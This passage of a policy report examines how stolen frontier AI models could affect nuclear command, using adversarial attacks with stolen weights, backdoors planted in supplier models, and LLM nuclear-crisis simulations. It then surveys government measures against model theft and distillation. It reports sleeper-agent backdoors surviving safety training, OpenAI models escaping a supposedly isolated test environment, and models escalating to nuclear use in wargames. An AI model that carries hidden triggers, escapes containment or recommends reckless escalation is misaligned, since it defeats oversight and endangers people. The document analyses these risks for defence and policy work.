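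No known case comes close to this scenario. The Chinese army's orders for DeepSeek systems show interest in using language models for command, though not of nuclear forces. Perimetr shows that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike may accept automation that others would reject. Long suggests that a leader with this fear might even want an AI imitation of himself to take over after his death. A stolen frontier model might look like a good starting point, but so would a downloaded one.

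A stolen model is much more likely to end up in an intelligence office than in nuclear command. Shanahan warns that language models used outside nuclear command could influence the assessments behind nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing that AI was involved. An analyst might use the model to summarise intercepted messages, and an error in the summary could reach a leader in a briefing. Because the model was stolen, the analyst might also have to hide its origin from the people who most needed to question its output, as Igor Kurchatov had to hide the source of his atomic secrets from Soviet colleagues.

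### Breaking into another state's nuclear command

A state could also use a stolen model to attack a rival's nuclear command system. The hackers would have to get into networks that are normally isolated, understand equipment they have probably never seen, and go unnoticed long enough to do something the staff would not catch.

A false launch order would be extremely difficult to pass off as real. As Hays describes the American system, crews check an order against sealed codes they already hold, two authorised people must act, and nobody knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws does not get its user past the sealed codes or the second person. Most American weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, which need a valid code before anyone can arm the weapon.

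Hackers would have a better chance of confusing the warning system or cutting communications, though both have backups. Orders can travel by satellite, ordinary radio and very low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. False data has also entered the warning system before without leading to a launch. In November 1979, a training tape error at the North American Aerospace Defense Command set off a false warning of a Soviet attack. Officials held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

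Replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems will create new openings for hackers, and weaknesses could last a long time. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. It lists disruption of command and control among the threats that AI could make worse. AI makes research cheap when ideas are easy to test. The paper estimates that generating and testing a thousand new algorithms for factorisation, a problem on which much encryption depends, would cost a few hundred dollars.

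That advantage mostly disappears against nuclear command, because hackers cannot easily test an attack without a realistic copy of the target. Encryption is the exception, since anyone can check whether a code-breaking method works. If an unreleased model had found a serious weakness in encryption, stealing that model could give a state a capability that other hacking models would not. The thief would still need access to the encrypted messages and a way around the physical safeguards.

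The closest evidence comes from ordinary networks. Kimi K3 broke through a simulated company network, Chinese hackers used Anthropic's models against about 30 real targets, and OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. The OpenAI accident matters most because it shows that isolation can fail without anyone intending it. But a nuclear network has its own cables, guards and codes, so a software company's test environment is a poor proxy for it.

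A stolen model would therefore be very unlikely to cause an unauthorised launch. Break-ins to the systems that support nuclear command are more plausible, and they could be dangerous even if the hackers only wanted information. The same satellites and radars often serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government that found an intruder in one of these systems during a crisis might be unable to tell whether the intruder was spying on its conventional forces or preparing to disable its nuclear ones.

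### Using stolen weights to fool a military model

Military suppliers increasingly build on commercial AI. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An enemy that has stolen the weights of a model inside a military product can use them to design a white-box attack, such as a small change to an image or document that makes the model give a wrong answer.

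A simplified example shows why the weights help. Suppose a model recognises missile launchers by multiplying the brightness of each of a million pixels by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten or darken every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, and so reduce it by

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

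Random changes to the pixels would mostly cancel each other out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.01. Knowing the weights makes the same barely visible amount of change a thousand times as effective. Real models are more complicated, and an attacker without the weights can learn something by querying the model or practising on a similar one. But an attacker who has the weights still starts with a large advantage.

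The attack works only if the military product uses the stolen version of the model or a closely related one. Suppliers often retrain models on their own data, which may stop an attack designed for the original from working. The attacker must also get the altered material in front of the right sensor or analyst, and other sources must not expose the resulting mistake. For example, a launcher hidden from a satellite camera might still appear on radar.

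There is no public record of anyone using stolen frontier weights this way. The most exposed link to nuclear forces is probably image analysis. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning to sort satellite pictures that support both nuclear and conventional targeting. Those tools may be unrelated to any commercial frontier model, in which case stealing one would be of little direct help. An enemy also does not always need to steal a model. If Lockheed Martin used one of Meta's published models, anyone could study the weights.

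The immediate result would more likely be a missed launcher or a wrong target than a false order. A state that hid its launchers from an enemy's AI could feel safer about keeping them in reserve, but if it made harmless trucks look like launchers, it could provoke the panic it wanted to avoid.

### A backdoor in the supplier's model

Most thieves want only to copy a model's weights. An intruder who could also edit the files might instead plant a backdoor that a chosen phrase, image or date would trigger, and leave the altered model for the company to sell.

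This could affect nuclear command only through a series of steps, any of which could fail. The company would have to miss the change and supply the altered version to a military customer. The backdoor would have to survive any later retraining and testing. The trigger would then have to reach the model on a network that may have no outside connection, and the bad answer would have to influence someone whose decisions mattered.

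The evidence is strongest for the backdoor itself. The Federation of American Scientists cites Anthropic's 2024 research on "sleeper agents", models with backdoors of this kind. In those experiments, safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Help Net Security compares the problem to a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing until its trigger arrives. An inspector cannot tell from a model's weights whether it will follow an order, and researchers who study how models work internally do not yet have an accepted way to find out.

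Limits on outgoing data, one of the main defences against theft, would not stop this attack, because the intruder alters the weights inside the company's systems instead of copying them out. The change could also be small, because low-rank adaptation can alter a model's behaviour by training relatively few numbers. A simpler and more effective defence is for the company to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and check the weights against it before every delivery. Changing even one number would alter the fingerprint, so the intruder would have to change the weights before the company recorded the fingerprint, or alter the record too.

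The Fireworks AI breach shows that outsiders can reach models before they are finished, when a backdoor would be hardest to notice. No one has reported that the intruders altered a model. An attacker could more easily plant poisoned text on the web for the company to collect, but would then have much less control over what the finished model does.

This route is less likely than a simple theft because so many things have to go right. But it could do more damage, because the victim itself would install the altered model and might give it access that no outside hacker could get.

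### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in imaginary nuclear crises. The results are relevant to any military that uses such a model for advice, whether it stole or bought the model.

In the most elaborate of these tests, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and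 only the side that made the move was told.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level of the game's scale.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In two of the three cases of all-out war, GPT-5.2 had chosen severe but lesser actions, and the game accidentally raised them to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The first column may also exaggerate how often the models used nuclear weapons. It apparently includes models that only threatened a strategic strike, because that threat ranks above tactical use on the scale.

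Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely reached the tactical level in open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers varied the country involved and some of the wording to produce 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

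The share of responses in which a model chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Most of these were threats. Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its responses, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation cases. A general who asked such a model the same question twice could get different advice, which designers of nuclear warning systems have tried to avoid.

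The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds between two invented countries, one with nuclear weapons and the other unable to retaliate, and asked them to choose only the tenth move. The test used a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

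These results cannot predict what would happen in a real crisis. In the games, nobody would die if a model launched a missile, and there were winners, which may have encouraged aggression. In Payne's simulation, the instructions described one leader as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play came from the role. Jensen's models had to pick from a short list of answers and had no staff to question them or allies to call. A real president would hear from several people, and a military adviser built on a language model would have its own instructions and training. Companies have also released more capable models since these tests.

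The tests are more useful as a warning about procurement, because they show that two models with similar general abilities can give very different advice, and that small changes in the question can change that advice. An army that retrained a stolen model would have to repeat such tests, because the original's advice would be a poor guide to the retrained copy's.

### Promises to keep people in control

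In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the agreement encouraging but notes that it is not binding. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having now made some commitment of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

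Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 similarly makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders and the requirement that people take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Participants at the 2025 workshop, however, knew of no official guidance or measures for judging a proposed use of AI in nuclear command. They also noted that governments had not agreed on what human control means in practice. A president with four minutes to accept or reject a model's recommendation would formally be in control, but might not have enough time to evaluate it.

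Efforts to make human control over nuclear weapons an international rule have had mixed results. An early draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included this commitment, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In January 2026 Hays found no binding international agreement on the subject. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed strategic warheads, expired the following month.

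None of these commitments covers where a model came from. A state could build a stolen model into its warning system and still keep its commitment, as long as a person made the final decision. The commitments also restrain only the country that owns the weapons, so they don't stop a rival from using a stolen model to attack that country's command system or planting a backdoor in a supplier's model.

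Shanahan wants American leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Governments could extend that rule to cover the model's origin, its later changes and the tests it had passed. This would help a country that had unknowingly bought a compromised model. But if a country had stolen its model, following the rule would mean telling its nuclear planners about the theft, and its spies would have good reason to resist that.

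## How seriously governments treat the danger

Some government actions against model theft are better evidence of real concern than others. An accusation against a rival is weak evidence because a minister can make one with little effort or risk. Guidance takes staff time, but companies can ignore it. A binding rule is stronger evidence because it forces somebody to act. The best evidence is a government knowingly accepting harm to its own interests, such as lost exports or a quarrel with an important trading partner.

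By early December 2026 the US government had issued many statements, a good deal of guidance and a few binding rules. It had not required AI companies to meet any particular level of security, and there was no public record of it sanctioning a company for distillation.

### The export control of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the American export control list for the first time, as part of a wider rule on AI chips called the AI Diffusion Rule. The control exempted open-weight models and covered closed ones trained with more than 10^26 calculations, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in ten months. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to much of the world, and would have had to follow security standards when storing them abroad.

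Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A former congressman praises that decision in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing that the Biden-era controls gave Chinese suppliers a reason to build alternatives.

Spies would have ignored the rule's licence requirement, so it could have hindered theft only indirectly, by reducing the number of foreign data centres that held the weights and making the rest guard them better. The officials who withdrew the rule objected mainly to the paperwork and to limits on chip sales to friendly countries, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that they didn't care about theft. But they dropped the control on weights too, and did not replace it.

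### A memorandum and a bill against distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum (NSTM-4). He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said the copiers could release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and could strip out guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

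Kratsios promised to share intelligence about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop best practices. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalty on anyone, though PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) presented these promises as a crackdown. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American think tank, called for specific ways to hold the copiers accountable and for action on their access to advanced chips.

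The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The accusation carried some diplomatic risk because President Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month.

Competition law complicates the promise to help companies coordinate. American developers exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they are unsure how much they can legally tell their competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry by stating that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, asked the two agencies to issue similar guidance for AI, which would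 cost the government little.

The day before Kratsios sent his memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). As introduced, the bill would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department would identify the companies behind "model extraction attacks" and the proxy services that help them.
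2. It would publish the attackers' names.
3. An interagency committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology.
4. The president could freeze their American assets, but would not have to.

The bill is mainly about distillation, despite its title. Its opening section mentions model weights, but its definition of an attack depends on "querying" a model, which means sending it requests. A hacker who copied the files would probably fall outside the definition, though other American laws already forbid such theft.

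The optional sanctions could be a weakness or a bargaining tool. Just Security defends them, arguing that a president who can delay or withdraw a penalty has something to trade for better behaviour. The bill would be cheap, at an estimated $35 million between 2026 and 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had not become law by early December.

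### The order that took two models offline

In early June 2026, the White House issued two documents that relied on companies to cooperate. One was President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which made it policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also ruled out using this voluntary programme to create a mandatory licence.

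Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Officials could help vet staff, stage mock attacks, protect data centres and do research that companies could not undertake alone. A company would need this kind of help to defend itself against a major state, but no company has to accept it. In the same memorandum, Trump told American intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies.

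The Commerce Department took a much harder line on 12 June, with the order that led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models worldwide. The licence requirement in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter covered even the company's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in Dawn.

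This was an unprecedented use of export control law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), and lawyers questioned whether that law lets the government decide who may use a model. They had little information to work from, because the government had not published the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

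The letter is the best evidence that senior American officials take military use of a frontier model seriously. They were willing to cut off paying customers and allied governments for almost three weeks, although Anthropic bore most of the cost. But the reported terms dealt only with who could use the models. They did not require Anthropic to guard the weights any better, so they would not have affected a spy already inside the company's network.

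The administration was much more cautious about penalising Chinese companies. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, five days after the letter to Anthropic. Officials accused DeepSeek of contributing to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. The administration held off in the same month that it let an American company lose business over a possible military use.

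### Threats of sanctions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions in July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). He repeated the threat in September, after three agencies issued their advisory on distillation. He wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, CNN reported. Trump was preparing to host Xi Jinping in Washington later that month.

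By early December, the US government had not publicly sanctioned anyone for distillation, but it had acted against Chinese companies for other reasons. The State Department sanctioned five firms connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, so stealing algorithmic insights has already led to penalties. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products because data sent to servers in China could reach the Chinese government, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). On 23 November, the Commerce Department put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on the Entity List in a case about the diversion of AI chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any chips.

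In March 2026 Just Security published the most detailed plan for going further. It proposes three phases, and the Chinese companies would have a chance to change their behaviour before each new phase.

1. The Commerce Department would add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List and normally refuse them licences. It would need only "reasonable cause to believe" that they threatened national security or foreign policy interests.
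2. The president would declare a national emergency over the copying of American models. American cloud companies could then no longer rent these developers computers for training, and the Treasury could freeze the assets of executives, engineers and proxy operators involved in the copying.
3. If the copying continued, the Treasury would freeze the developers' own American assets. Foreign cloud companies that kept serving them would risk the same treatment.

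The plan is meant to avoid a sudden break with China, which could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs. It also addresses evasion through new subsidiaries, which Chinese technology companies have set up within weeks of earlier listings. The first phase might not cover these subsidiaries, but the third would automatically cover any company in which a sanctioned developer owned at least half.

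Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces. According to Anthropic, Zhipu was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. This is an imperfect test, because the listing came before the accusations and did not depend on whether Zhipu stopped copying. But the list restricts purchases of American technology, which may barely affect a developer that reaches Claude through a proxy with false identities.

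### The request about cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

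The agency asked two companies to stop a line of research because it was concerned about the nation's secrets rather than lost sales. The request carried no reported penalty, but it was a more serious step than publishing advice.

### Chips and the defence bill

In January 2026 the US administration made it easier to sell advanced chips to China. It had normally refused licences for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but it began to review applications for sales to commercial Chinese buyers case by case. With more chips, China could make more use of a stolen model, and the administration accepted that risk for the sake of trade.

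Policy has since moved the other way. In November the Commerce Department began to require licences for chips going to data centres that let Chinese companies use computing power equivalent to about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It should make training a frontier model harder, but it would do less to stop someone from running a stolen one. If one copy takes 25 H100s, 330 chips could run 13 copies. A thief might still hesitate to put stolen weights on rented computers, where the provider could discover them.

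Congress wants to go further, through three measures attached to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of tracking their location or checking inventories.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would impose American controls if they did not.

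Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last senator whose approval was needed had approved the measures. Congress still had to pass the defence bill that contained them, as it has done every year for half a century. The White House had helped draft parts of the measures but had not endorsed them as of early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

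These controls would have real costs, but foreign companies would bear much of them. The Dutch equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, but had already told investors to expect nothing from China.

One of the members of Congress who voted for strict controls on satellite exports in 1998 argues in Townhall that Congress is repeating that mistake with AI chips. Foreign manufacturers responded to the 1998 controls by selling satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If Chinese chips become plentiful, American export controls will do less to limit the use of a stolen model.

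The push for these controls is weak evidence that lawmakers are worried about model theft in particular. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest momentum in Congress to a scandal over suspected Chinese intelligence links to Nvidia's chief executive. None of the three measures would require an AI company to protect its weights.

### Why no laboratory has to meet a security standard

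The nearest thing to a federal security standard for AI companies applies only to Pentagon suppliers, so a leading developer could avoid it by turning down military work. In the defence act passed in December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors and put them into contracts. The requirements must address the "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems", according to a passage quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*.

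Congress also required the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that the department will favour speed, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy in January declaring that "speed wins". According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), another section of the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. The guidance addresses the right attackers, but companies do not have to follow it.

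A separate bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, would include the theft of model weights among the incidents covered by rules for Pentagon AI contractors. California has gone further than the federal government in one respect. Since January 2026, its law on frontier AI has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow those practices, but each developer chooses its own level of protection. The law treats a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft by a foreign state that injures no one.

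The lack of a standard is the strongest reason to doubt that the American government treats theft as an emergency. Officials have read the RAND scale, and two leading companies are reportedly at or just below SL3. The government may instead be holding back because RAND's higher levels partly depend on technology that does not exist yet, and because a badly written rule could slow American companies without keeping spies out. Those are good reasons not to demand SL5 immediately, but weak arguments against requiring two-person approval or an outside audit.

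### Military harm or commercial loss

American officials have given quite different reasons for acting.

| Measure | Main harm officials cited |
|---|---|
| Export control on weights, January 2025 | Military use, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| NSTM-4, April 2026 | Cheap copies of American models without their guardrails |
| H.R. 8283, April 2026 | Damage to national security, intellectual property and competitiveness |
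| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Theft of intellectual property, and attacks on computer systems |
| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Loss of military advantage, and enemies disabling or altering AI that American forces use |
| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | Use by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere |
| Advisory on distillation, September 2026 | Chinese companies saving time and money at American companies' expense |

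The measures aimed most directly at copying tend to emphasise commercial loss. The letter to Anthropic, the clearest response to a military danger, was about access. None of these measures is publicly known to cite nuclear command. The 2025 rule did mention weapons of mass destruction, but the concern was that AI might help someone build them. Officials may say more in private, since Trump ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11.

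### Whether theft claims serve the industry

Critics suspect that talk of theft protects American companies' profits. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and American companies that charge for closed models would benefit if their government imposed sanctions on the Chinese developers. Critics also see hypocrisy in complaints from companies that face lawsuits over their own training data. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February 2026, Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, replied that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

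Just Security answers that the Chinese developers relied on fraud, and that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts. More importantly, it argues, the United States has a reason to act if copied abilities are likely to reach the Chinese armed forces, whatever American developers did to get their data.

This reply works if the military danger is real, and it is strongest for models the Chinese armed forces already use, such as DeepSeek's. It does not justify every measure companies might want. Officials who talk mainly about lost sales make the critics' suspicion more plausible.

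The government's record doesn't fully support either side. It readily offered companies things they wanted, such as intelligence about who was copying their models, and did not impose security rules that would have cost them money. But the June letter badly hurt Anthropic, and chip controls hurt Nvidia. Industry groups also worry about H.R. 8283, because it would make cloud companies check their customers more carefully. A government acting only for the industry would probably have avoided all three.

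### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same range. Signatories should also consider other attackers they expect, which could include foreign intelligence services, but the code sets no fixed level of protection against them.

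The AI Act excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it is meant to protect public safety rather than to guard against an enemy's armed forces. It also costs Europe relatively little, since most of the companies that must improve their security are American. Even so, the EU has made protecting frontier models a general legal duty, and the US federal government has not.

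Britain has relied on guidance. In 2023 its National Cyber Security Centre, with American and other foreign agencies, published advice that warned developers about attackers who might acquire a model's weights or reconstruct its abilities by querying it. In January 2025 the government added a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI, and the following month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's tests of leading models help officials judge what a thief would gain. But Britain has no law that sets a security level for model weights, and it has few frontier developers.

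### China and Russia

China protects its researchers and their knowledge more carefully than it protects finished models. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These restrictions make it harder for researchers to learn from foreign colleagues and may drive some to leave for good, so China's willingness to impose them suggests real concern. But the authorities also feared that the United States might detain Chinese executives as bargaining chips, a concern unrelated to theft.

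China's export rules follow a similar pattern. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including software that recommends content to individual users. This gave it a say in any sale of the video app TikTok, which served clear commercial and political interests but no obvious military one. Chinese companies have also been free to publish the weights of some of their best models, so the government evidently does not consider every set of weights a military secret.

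The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also issues public warnings about AI. In August 2025 it said that poisoned training data could make models produce false or harmful answers. This warning is closer to concern about planted backdoors than to concern about theft.

Lutnick named Russian military intelligence as a possible user of Anthropic's models, and H.R. 8283 lists Russia beside China as a country of concern. The hackers who took a drone maker's vision software had suspected links to the Russian state, but there is no publicly confirmed case of Russia stealing a frontier model. There is also little public evidence of how Russia guards its own models, which trail the leading American and Chinese models and would be less attractive to steal.
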